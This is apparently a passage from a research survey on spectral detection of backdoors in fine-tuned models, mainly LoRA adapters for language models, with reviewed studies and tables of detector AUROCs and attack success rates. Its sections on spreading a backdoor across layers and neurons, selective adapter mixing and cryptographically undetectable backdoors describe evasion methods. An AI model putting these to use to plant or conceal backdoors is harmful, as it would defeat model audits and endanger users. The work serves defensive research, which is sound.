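The shape of the change was more informative than its size for all three models. Lelle found the opposite with adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Statistics based on the size of the change had AUROCs of up to 1.000, while measures of spectral concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle concludes that the backdoor makes the change larger across many matrices instead of concentrating it in a few directions. That may be too strong, because low entropy is a sign of concentration, and the average entropy of the feed-forward matrices was lower in backdoored adapters, with an AUROC of 0.92.

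Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices in one layer, whereas Lelle examined every layer and found the largest differences in the feed-forward part. The backdoor increased the average size of the weight change by 2% to 3% there, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices. The models, tasks and poisoning rates also differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the two studies' disagreement.

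Statistics on an adapter's size and shape may not be enough to identify what it learned. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they could not identify the training objective, so the researchers added a third kind of statistic, which measures how closely an adapter's top singular vectors align with those of an average healthy adapter.

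### Attacks the detector has not seen

A hub cannot know which attacks it will face, so *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks that were missing from their training data. It used a public library of 13,300 adapters released with PEFTGuard, mainly those for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first test used four attacks on a news classification task, training each detector on one and testing it on the other three.

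An earlier version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector had a mean AUROC of 0.48 across the 12 combinations, slightly worse than chance. Even when it was trained and tested on the same attack, it scored only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 on three of the four attacks. Its scores depended mostly on the test attack and hardly at all on the training attack, so the novelty of the test attacks was probably not the main reason for the low mean.

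The comparison was also somewhat unfavorable to the detector, because the tested version reduced one layer to five numbers instead of 20, and the library contains only two of the four attention matrices that the newer version uses. The result shows that a small summary of one layer can fail badly on a different collection of adapters, but not how the 20-number version would have done.

Z-PEFT, the detector that Pitzalis and colleagues propose, keeps much more detail. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. For each head, Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics, including the eight largest singular values, for each of the query matrix, the value matrix and their sum. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, which again go into a logistic regression.

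| Adapters in the test | Z-PEFT's AUROC |
|---|---|
| New adapters from familiar attacks and settings | 0.999 |
| Unseen attack, after training on one other attack | 0.87 on average |
| Unseen attack, after training on the other attacks | 0.94 on average |
| Unseen attack on instruction-following data, after mixed training | 0.64 |
| Unseen rank, from 8 to 2048 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Unseen AdaLoRA adapters | 0.26 |

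The earlier detector had an AUROC of 0.47 in the test where Z-PEFT had 0.94. Even 0.94 may be too low for screening a hub. If clean and backdoored scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 45% of backdoored adapters at a false positive rate of 1%.

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. An AUROC of 0.26 means that Z-PEFT usually gave clean AdaLoRA adapters higher scores than backdoored ones. When its training data included AdaLoRA adapters, it perfectly separated new clean ones from new backdoored ones. The backdoors had left a usable trace, but the detector had learned what clean adapters look like from adapters made with other methods, so it ranked the AdaLoRA adapters in the wrong order. A defender would need to know this had happened before reversing the scores.

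Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately imitates the statistics of clean adapters. An attacker might evade detection fairly well by accident, simply by using a training method the defender has not seen.

### How honest adapters set the threshold

A backdoor has to stand out from the ordinary variation among honest adapters, which differ in their tasks, training settings and random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Suppose a statistic follows a bell curve with standard deviation s among honest adapters, and a backdoor shifts the whole curve upward. A cutoff that flags 1% of honest adapters lies 2.33s above their average. To catch 90% of backdoored adapters, the shift must be at least 2.33s + 1.28s, or about 3.6s. This practical threshold depends on the population of honest adapters, so a backdoor can fall below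 it even if its direction would show up clearly in an idealized matrix of noise.

Lelle's experiments show how much the threshold can change. The best statistic for the 1.5-billion-parameter model measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are distributed across 196 matrices. It is the standard deviation of the Frobenius norms of ΔW, each adjusted for the size of the matrix. Lelle applied the same statistic to a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, with the same task and trigger. The shifts and variations below are in millionths, and the last row applies the 3.6s rule.

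| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Average shift from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Shift needed to catch 90% at 1% false positives | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The shift was slightly larger than necessary in the smaller model and about 14 times too small in the larger one. The random seed affected the statistic more than the poison did. Across all amounts of poison, adapters trained with one seed scored between 57.3 and 60.0, while those trained with another scored between 61.4 and 63.8. The statistic could therefore distinguish these two seeds, but not clean adapters from backdoored ones. None of the 18 other weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70.

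With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time in the larger model and 31% of the time in the smaller one, even though the trace was fainter in the larger model. Changing the base model thus made the backdoor both more reliable and harder to detect, without the attacker trying to evade detection.

Four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable cutoff. By the same ranking argument that limits WeightWatch's false alarms, a fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the first four. The perfect result at 1.5 billion parameters may well be fragile, because the lowest backdoored adapter scored only 1% higher than the highest clean one. An estimate of s from four values is also very uncertain, and the true value could be almost four times the estimate. The failure at 7 billion parameters is harder to blame on the small sample, because the backdoored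 scores already overlapped the clean ones and more clean adapters could only raise the cutoff needed to avoid false alarms.

Small samples can also make a useless statistic look perfect. Lelle compared three clean adapters with three backdoored ones for a third model, which has 1 billion parameters and comes from a different family. The statistic from the first model scored 0.56, but four others separated the groups perfectly. A statistic unrelated to backdoors has a one in ten chance of doing this, since the backdoored adapters could all score higher or all score lower than the clean ones, and Lelle had many candidates to choose from.

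Even within one base model, a cutoff that works in one setting may not work in another. The cutoff for rank-16 adapters missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Setting a new cutoff for each rank fixed this in these small tests, and adapters normally come with a file that states their rank.

Lelle's behavioral test was less sensitive to the base model. It adds candidate phrases to known prompt injections and checks whether any phrase makes the classifier label the injections benign much more often than the other phrases do. With the cutoff from the smallest Qwen model, the test flagged all six backdoored adapters tested at 7 billion parameters but not the clean one.

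This test depends on guessing a phrase close enough to the trigger. When Lelle removed every phrase that resembled the trigger, the test missed 5 of 30 backdoored adapters at 1.5 billion parameters. With a different trigger and no similar phrases, the backdoored adapters scored 0.019 to 0.031, a range that includes the 0.029 scored by a clean one. The weight-based and behavioral tests fail for different reasons, and a defender could use both.

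### Calibrating against honest fine-tunes

A better statistic would remove the variation that clean fine-tunes share. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this while trying to read the trigger from ΔW. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it in the early layers. The raw ranking is almost useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the score reflects the base model rather than the fine-tuning.

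Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes, and counts how many standard deviations it lies above their average. This filters out common tokens that every fine-tune amplifies, so that tokens amplified only in the suspect model stand out. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. Without the comparison, the method recovered nothing. Five clean fine-tunes are enough, and the defender needs no backdoored examples.

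The method can still raise false alarms when the suspect and reference models are trained with different settings. It flagged two of six clean models in this case. Rescaling each ΔW to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms without losing any detections. This correction takes little compute, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

Clean fine-tunes trained without the trigger may also be the wrong comparison. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the matching controls. The method had found a phrase that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize, whether or not the phrase activated anything harmful, so a defender would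 still have to test what the phrase does.

A backdoor may not depend on the part of ΔW that reveals it. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Lelle similarly found that the feed-forward matrices that changed most in one adapter were not the most important for the attack. The matrices that write to the residual stream had changed the least of the three kinds, but replacing their outputs with those of a clean adapter in just four layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. An attacker might therefore be able to remove a visible trace without damaging the backdoor.

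## How far a behavior can be spread through the weights

An attacker can try to hide a backdoor in the weights by dividing it among many directions of one matrix or among many matrices. Within one matrix, the largest singular value must stay at or above a fixed limit for the backdoor to work. Dividing the behavior among layers avoids that limit. In image classifiers, a backdoor spread over many neurons survived most of the defenses that remove ordinary backdoors.

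### The limit within one matrix

Suppose a backdoor depends on a single linear layer. When the trigger appears, the layer receives an activation vector a, and the backdoor works only if fine-tuning has changed the layer's output by a vector b. This requires ΔW·a = b. A matrix cannot lengthen any vector by more than its largest singular value, so

σ₁ ≥ ‖b‖ / ‖a‖.

If a has length 10 and b has length 2, then σ₁ must be at least 0.2. The smallest weight change that works is a single piece of strength 0.2.

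The attacker could split the change between two perpendicular directions. Each would receive a component of a with length 7.07 and produce a component of b with length 1.41. The ratio 1.41/7.07 is still 0.2, so ΔW would have two singular values of 0.2 instead of one. This lowers the spectral concentration from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the largest singular value the same.

Using several triggers for the same response makes the behavior harder to hide. If the activations of k triggers are perpendicular and equally long, applying the bound to their sum gives σ₁ ≥ √k‖b‖/‖a‖. Four triggers would require a singular value of at least 0.4.

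The attacker can lower the limit by making the trigger's activation, a, longer or the change in the output, b, shorter. Earlier layers might amplify a, or later layers might amplify the effect of a small b. If the original model doesn't already do this for the chosen trigger, the attacker has to change other weights.

The limit also doesn't guarantee detection. If benign fine-tuning gives the same matrix a largest singular value of 1, a backdoor that needs only 0.2 may not change that value at all. This may be one reason the largest singular value was weak on its own in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

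### Dividing the behavior among layers

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If L layers each contribute b/L, their contributions add up to b, and each layer needs a singular value of only

‖b‖ / (L‖a‖).

This assumes that the trigger's activation has the same norm in every layer and that later layers pass earlier contributions along unchanged. Real layers are nonlinear and may amplify or cancel those contributions.

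Spreading a behavior across layers hides it better than dividing the poisoned examples into groups, which left the total excess variance almost unchanged. Splitting a weight change equally among L layers reduces the total of its squared singular values to 1/L of the original, because each of the L pieces has 1/L of the original strength and L × (1/L)² = 1/L.

A defender can recover some of the signal by pooling the layers. Suppose the part of each 4096 × 4096 weight change unrelated to the backdoor looks like independent noise with standard deviation τ, so an added piece affects the largest singular value once the piece's strength exceeds 64τ. The backdoor needs a total strength of 320τ, which the attacker divides equally among 16 layers.

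| Matrix the defender decomposes | Strength of the backdoor | Random-matrix limit |
|---|---|---|
| One layer containing the whole backdoor | 320τ | 64τ |
| One of the 16 layers | 20τ | 64τ |
| All 16 layers placed side by side | 80τ | 128τ |
| The sum of all 16 layers | 320τ | 256τ |

Placing the matrices side by side makes the pieces of the backdoor reinforce one another, because they all write to the same output direction. Adding the matrices restores the backdoor to full strength while the noise grows only fourfold, but this helps only if the trigger's activation also points the same way in every layer's input coordinates. In a real transformer, the matrices that write to the residual stream read from internal coordinates that differ between layers, so a defender could place them side by side but would gain little by adding them.

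A defender who examines one matrix at a time can detect this backdoor only if the attacker spreads it over fewer than five layers. Placing the matrices side by side makes it detectable in up to eight layers. Summing the squared entries of all 16 matrices would not help, because the backdoor's expected contribution is only about a quarter of the random variation in that total. Benign fine-tuning can also produce directions common to several layers, so the defender would still need clean models for comparison.

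These calculations describe an ideal attacker, and ordinary training may not spread a backdoor so evenly. Lelle replaced a backdoored adapter's feed-forward outputs with clean ones in four consecutive layers at a time. At 13 of the 25 possible positions, this cut the attack success rate from 73% to below 30%. Replacing layers 18 to 21 or layers 22 to 25 cut it to 17% or less, although the two groups share no layers. If all 28 layers had contributed equally and independently, replacing four would have removed only a seventh of the effect. The layers may instead work in sequence, each depending on the ones before it. The backdoor may also have been so close to failing that losing any part disabled it.

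A detector that examines only one layer is especially easy to evade by spreading a behavior across layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their adapters at a single late layer, so their perfect detection rate does not cover backdoors spread this way. When they compared layers, separability was much better in late layers than in early ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several measures, it was 0.79 at layer 21 but 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. The comparison does not establish whether a backdoor works equally well in an early layer.

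### Hiding the ratio or the size

Statistics on the shape of a weight change and statistics on its size fail in different ways. Suppose the backdoor needs a singular value of 1 in a rank-16 adapter, and the honest task produces fifteen others of 0.5. The attacker can make the spectrum less concentrated by strengthening the other fifteen directions, but this makes the whole change larger.

| Singular values | Spectral concentration | Frobenius norm |
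|---|---|---|
| One of 1 and fifteen of 0.5 | 0.118 | 2.18 |
| One of 1 and fifteen of 0.6 | 0.100 | 2.53 |
| Sixteen of 1 | 0.0625 | 4.00 |

If the largest singular value is σ₁ and the rank is r, the smallest Frobenius norm compatible with a concentration c is

σ₁ √(1 + (1/c − 1)²/(r − 1)).

Making all the singular values equal would increase the norm by 84%. The attacker doesn't need to make them all equal, since the singular values of benign adapters aren't perfectly equal either. Lowering the concentration to 0.100 would increase the norm by 16%.

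Whether a defender would notice a 16% increase depends on how much benign adapters vary. It would be obvious in Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model, where increases of 2% to 3% were enough to reveal backdoors. It would be much harder to notice in a mixed collection of adapters with different tasks and training settings.

The added directions change the output for any input that activates them, so they also have to avoid harming the model's ordinary performance.

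Halving every singular value in the matrix halves the norm and leaves the concentration at 0.118, but it also halves the backdoor's effect on the output. An attacker who changes only one matrix therefore has to choose between a suspicious concentration, a larger norm and a weaker backdoor. Dividing the behavior among 16 layers could avoid this choice. Each matrix would need a piece with a strength of only 0.06, well below the honest values of 0.5, so neither statistic would change much.

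### Spreading a backdoor over many neurons

Xu and colleagues ran the most extensive experiments on spreading backdoors through weights, using image classifiers. For each neuron, they measured how much its output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In models backdoored with existing attacks, including attacks designed to hide in the representations, a few neurons reacted far more strongly than the rest. Setting the most reactive neurons to zero removed the backdoor in all ten attacks they tested this way, with little loss of accuracy. The measurement requires the trigger, so it helps explain how the backdoors work but isn't a practical defense.

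In an attack called Grond, the attacker controls the training and repeatedly weakens any neuron that becomes unusually sensitive, so the network has to rely on many neurons to recognize the trigger. The resulting model classified 93.4% of clean images correctly, about the same as models with other backdoors, and its attack success rate was 98.0%.

The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after each of nine defenses, with 5% of the training images poisoned. It compares Grond with BadNets, a simple patch attack, and with Qi and colleagues' Adap-Blend, which hides in the representations.

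| Defense | How it works | BadNets | Adap-Blend | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| FP | Prunes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes | 71.7% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| ANP | Prunes neurons that noise in the weights reveals as suspicious | 1.1% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| CLP | Prunes neurons that could greatly amplify a change in their input | 49.0% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
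| RNP | Prunes neurons exposed by unlearning and relearning the normal task | 13.8% | 1.6% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 44.0% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes in a way that shrinks unusually large weights | 2.8% | 22.4% | 80.1% |
| I-BAU | Fine-tunes against changes to the input that mislead the model | 76.0% | 37.3% | 93.9% |
| FST | Fine-tunes while pushing the model away from its original features | 13.1% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
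| BTI-DBF(U) | Fine-tunes against a reconstructed trigger | 13.1% | 7.1% | 99.0% |

Each of the 12 existing attacks fell below a 60% success rate under at least one of these defenses, while Grond never fell below 80%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Grond's success rate averaged 92% after three defenses.

The comparison is somewhat hard on Adap-Blend, because 5% is far above the poisoning rate it was designed for.

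These defenses try to repair a model without having to decide whether it contains a backdoor. Only CLP relies on a clearly spectral quantity, an upper bound on how much each neuron can amplify a change in its input. For a linear map, this is the largest singular value. Grond uses the same bound to decide which neurons to weaken, so it is adaptive against CLP in particular. Even so, Adap-Blend, which wasn't designed to evade CLP, survived it better than Grond did. Grond's advantage is that it survives many different defenses.

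A separate test on a newer image network also suggests that spreading matters. Without the spreading step, the FT-SAM defense cut the trigger's success rate from 96.8% to 2.4%. With the step, the same trigger still worked 92.0% of the time after FT-SAM. The CLP defense made almost no difference to either version.

For transformers, Xu and colleagues spread the backdoor in a spectral sense by weakening any attention head whose largest singular value was unusually high. The attack success rate remained between 85% and 100% after each of three fine-tuning defenses. The researchers did not test whether a spectral detector could still recognize these models.

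### The designers' own countermeasures

Xu and colleagues tested two defenses aimed at Grond. In one, the defender knows the trigger and prunes the neurons that react most strongly to it. No cutoff removed the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the backdoor and the normal task rely on many of the same neurons. The result is fairly strong evidence because a real defender would know much less.

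The other defense added noise to the weights of the normalization layers. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, but the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time. A clean model lost about as much accuracy, so the noise did not reveal the backdoor either.

Surviving both defenses is a limited test, because Grond's designers chose them and neither combines weak signals from many neurons or layers. The designers also ran five existing detectors on 20 backdoored models at each of three poisoning rates. No detector flagged more than five of the 20 models at any poisoning rate, but none of the detectors examines the spectrum of the weights. The tests therefore don't show whether a spectral test that pools signals across neurons or layers would detect Grond.

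### Where spreading failed

Some defenses greatly weakened Grond on some networks. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM cut its success rate from 81% to 17%. On VGG16, I-BAU cut it from 95% to 15% when the attacker had prepared the trigger on a different kind of network, but only from 90% to 77% when the attacker had used the same kind.

The spreading step made BadNets and several other backdoors much more resistant to ANP, but it helped little for three attacks with nearly invisible triggers. Xu and colleagues suggest that these three need strongly reacting neurons to turn a tiny change in the image into a different label.

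Attacking through the data alone worked much less well. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by adding poisoned images to other classes as well, without changing the training procedure. Their best version succeeded 90.8% of the time with no defense but only 5.8% of the time after CLP. Qi and colleagues had hidden a backdoor in the representations using only poisoned data, but this experiment did not hide one in the weights. This was only one experiment, so a better data-only method may exist.

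### Strength and persistence

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can also remove a backdoor. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) examines when clean LoRA training overrides a backdoor already present in a language model. The paper measures the spectral strength of the clean update, not the backdoor.

They analyze a linear classifier with weights W and a clean update ΔW, which the defender multiplies by a scale s. The input has length 1. On a triggered input, W favors the attacker's label and sΔW has to outweigh it. A matrix can shift the scores only in proportion to its largest singular value, so each side's influence can be written as a share of the most it could achieve:

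- ρ_bd is the strength with which W favors the attacker's label when the trigger is present.
- ρ_cl is the strength with which ΔW favors the correct label on a clean input.
- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change ΔW's effect.

If ρ_cl is greater than ρ_tr, the correct label wins whenever

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × [σ₁(W) / σ₁(ΔW)].

Suppose the largest singular value of W is 20 times that of ΔW, with ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.15. The condition then requires a scale above 40, while the standard scale in Luong and Chen's experiments was 1 or 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller scale might also work.

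The experimental results are consistent with this. Across three language models, three tasks and two triggers, the backdoor still worked at least 84% of the time after clean LoRA training. After full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the success rate varied much more, from 9% to 100%. As the researchers increased the scale of a LoRA update after training, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At a scale of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

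Luong and Chen also propose a modified form of LoRA that strengthens the clean update and steers it away from the main directions of W. On two sentiment tasks, it cut the attack success rate to 17% or less in every case. On a grammaticality task, it left one backdoor working 75% of the time. They report the best of several runs for their own method, so typical results may be worse.

In this model, a backdoor's persistence depends on how strongly it affects the final scores. Dividing the backdoor among several layers would not make it easier to override if the combined effect stayed the same, but weakening it would, since halving ρ_bd halves the required scale. An attacker who hides a backdoor by weakening it therefore risks losing it when a user fine-tunes the model.

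Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Luong and Chen's work to support the idea that simple backdoors dominate an adapter's weight change. But Luong and Chen found that clean updates are weak compared with the pretrained weights, which is a different claim and does not show that a backdoor has to be concentrated in a few directions.

### Does stealth make a backdoor less effective?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conjecture that stealthier backdoors are less effective. This clearly holds if the attacker hides the backdoor by making the update smaller. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) mixed a heavily poisoned adapter with a clean one. They measured stealth by the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the real trigger that still set off the backdoor. The table gives their results for an adapter that masks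 personal information.

| How the adapters were mixed | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight on the poisoned adapter | 28.8% | 2.2% |
| Medium weight | 56.7% | 13.5% |
| High weight | 77.0% | 31.9% |
| Selective mixing | 76.6% | 18.2% |

With uniform mixing, making the backdoor more reliable also causes more false triggers. An attacker can improve this tradeoff with selective mixing, which favors the clean adapter in the parts that matter most for the normal task. This achieves nearly the same success rate with far fewer false triggers.

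Chen and colleagues also ran PEFTGuard, the learned classifier of adapter weights, on adapters for four tasks. It labeled every adapter clean, including the backdoored ones. It may be unsuited to these adapters, so the result is not good evidence that mixing hid the backdoor. A detector that analyzes the model's internal computation gives a more useful comparison, with an AUROC 0.07 to 0.16 lower for selectively mixed adapters than for directly poisoned ones. Neither detector isolates the singular values, so the study does not measure spectral stealth.

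Spreading a backdoor through the weights seems to reduce performance less than shrinking it does. With no defense, Grond's success rate was only two percentage points below BadNets's, and there was no clear loss of accuracy. The main drawback was that the attacker had to control the training.

Xu and colleagues normally left the labels of Grond's poisoned images unchanged, but they also tested a variant with mislabeled images. The results for this variant show that the strongest backdoor is not always the easiest to remove.

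| Labels | Share of data poisoned | Success with no defense | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |
| Correct | 1% | 93.5% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| Correct | 0.5% | 92.9% | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Mislabeled | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mislabeled | 1% | 100% | 40.8% | 47.0% |
| Mislabeled | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, mislabeling made the backdoor perfectly reliable, but FT-SAM then removed it completely, which fits the conjecture. At 0.5%, the mislabeled version was both more reliable and harder to remove than the correctly labeled one. The results are too erratic to establish a general rule, but they show that a backdoor can sometimes survive a defense without being less reliable.

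Lelle's comparison of adapter ranks goes against the conjecture. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at rank 32. But the average norms of the feed-forward matrices increased by a larger percentage at rank 8 (2.5% to 4.6%) than at rank 32 (1.5% to 2.6%). Clean adapters have larger norms at higher ranks, so a similar absolute increase is a smaller percentage. Each comparison involves only three clean and three backdoored adapters, and nobody was trying to hide the backdoor.

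None of these studies varied how widely a LoRA backdoor was spread while measuring both its success rate and a spectral detector's response, so the conjecture is still untested for the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had in mind.

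## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An attack that evades every detector its designers tried may still be caught by another. Cryptography offers a stronger standard, under which detecting the backdoor would require solving a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Backdoors that come close to this standard exist for some very simple networks. Two recent attempts to extend the result to modern image classifiers have much weaker support.

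### Unnoticed and undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training procedure with an attacker's procedure that also produces a secret key for triggering the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish between models produced by the two procedures. Efficient means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A detector's distinguishing advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate. If no efficient detector can have an advantage above 0.02, one with a 1% false positive rate detects at most 3% of backdoored models.

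Xu and colleagues ran five existing detectors on Grond, and another might have caught it. A proof of undetectability is a much stronger claim because it covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented. But it depends on an unproven assumption that a certain problem is hard, and on a precise description of what clean models look like.

The two main forms of undetectability are black-box, where the detector can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and white-box, where the detector receives all the weights. Spectral defenses examine weights or internal activations, so only white-box undetectability guarantees that they fail.

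Goldwasser and colleagues show how to give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense. They use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message but that anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the network alongside the original classifier. An input triggers the backdoor if some of its least important digits form a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. However, someone who reads the weights could notice the signature check, so the backdoor is not undetectable in the white-box sense.

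### One weak, sparse direction

One of their white-box results concerns a network with a single layer of random weights. For an input x with d coordinates, the network computes m features, averages them and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold τ:

(1/m) Σ max(0, gᵢ·x) > τ.

In an honest network, the entries of each weight vector gᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and training sets only τ. The attacker instead draws the weight vectors with covariance

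I + θννᵀ,

where ν is a secret vector of length 1 with at most about √d nonzero coordinates. The weights then vary slightly more along ν. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to an input, which raises the average.

Detecting this extra variance is a problem called sparse PCA. The table compares four tests when inputs have a million coordinates, the network has a million features, ν has 1,000 nonzero coordinates, and θ is 0.5.

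| Test | Effect of the spike | Random variation in clean weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | None, since 0.5 is below the limit √(d/m) = 1 | Bulk extends to 4 | Misses the spike |
| Variance of each coordinate | Adds 0.0005 to 1,000 of them | Sampling error of 0.0014 | Misses the spike |
| Total variance | Adds 0.5 | Sampling error of 1.4 | Guesses correctly 57% of the time |
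| Search of every set of 1,000 coordinates | Adds 0.5 within the right set | At most about 0.34 in any set | Finds the spike, but has to check about 10^3,432 sets |

A defender who knew ν would detect the backdoor immediately, because the variance along ν would be 1.5 instead of 1, with a sampling error of only 0.0014. The attacker uses a single direction rather than spreading the backdoor over many directions or layers. That direction is too weak to stand out in the spectrum, and finding it by search takes too much computation. Pooling tests helps little, because there are no other weak signals to add.

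The total variance still gives the defender a small advantage. That advantage stays the same if the numbers of coordinates and features grow together, so θ has to shrink for the backdoor to become undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that θ stay bounded, which is too weak a condition. With four times as many features as coordinates, a spike of 1 would be visible even in the spectrum, because the spectral detection threshold would be 0.5.

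The backdoor also adds little to the effect the trigger would have on a clean network. For a typical input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. Adding 2ν raises it to about 1.06 in the backdoored network, but adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input would raise it to 0.89 in a clean one. Both averages would usually exceed a threshold low enough to be useful for ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as an illustration and did not try to optimize it.

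### What the guarantee rests on

The hardness of sparse PCA is in turn based on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose 10,000 people are each equally likely to know or not know any other person in the group. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 21 members. Now suppose someone secretly introduces 40 of them to one another. Checking every possible group of 40 would reveal them, but no known efficient algorithm can detect groups much smaller than √10,000 = 100. The conjecture is that no such algorithm exists. An efficient detector for the backdoor would solve sparse PCA and therefore detect planted cliques, which would refute the conjecture.

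Cryptographers normally want a detector's advantage to be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power as the problem size n grows. Eggen and colleagues point out that the advantage here tends to zero but is not negligible. For example, 1/ln d also tends to zero, but it is still 0.12 when d is 4,096 and 0.07 when d is a million. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the planted clique conjecture doesn't specify how fast the advantage falls. The guarantee therefore gives no maximum detection rate for a network of any particular size.

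A second white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues has a stronger foundation and uses a one-layer network of cosines instead of the max(0, ·) function. The attacker draws the weights so that their components along a secret direction cluster near evenly spaced values. The trigger shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which are used to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Spectral methods rely on unusual variance, but here the variance is nearly normal.

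In both constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to draw the weights, so a customer who verified that the provider ran the right algorithm on the right data could still receive a backdoored model. But the proofs cover only networks with one layer of random weights, whereas every layer of a practical network is trained. Anyone who sees both an input and its triggered version can also subtract one from the other and reuse the difference as a trigger. Whether these backdoors would survive further training is an open question.

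### What data poisoning cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison data does not control the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot give a backdoor one kind of cryptographic protection.

A backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. If the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, successful training amounts to learning the rule from labeled examples. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could learn it the same way, so the attacker could not plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

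Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered examples, which few real defenders would have. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so a poisoned backdoor could still be hard to detect. But the theorem means that the secret rule cannot be harder to learn than it was to plant.

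### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues tried to adapt the sparse PCA backdoor to a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a Vision Transformer. A random direction would have no connection to what a trained network has learned, so they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the network's activations for two classes, took the direction that best separated them, and kept only its largest entries. They then added a layer just before the output to strengthen that direction, and searched for a faint image pattern that pushes activations along it. Finally, they merged the added layer into the output layer, so the model kept its original architecture.

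The table shows six of the 16 cases they tested. Besides CIFAR-10, the data sets contain images of blood cells and of tissue.

| Network | Source and target class | Trigger success, clean model | Trigger success, backdoored model | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet18 | Deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
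| ResNet18 | Background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Vision Transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Vision Transformer | Car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Vision Transformer | Fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

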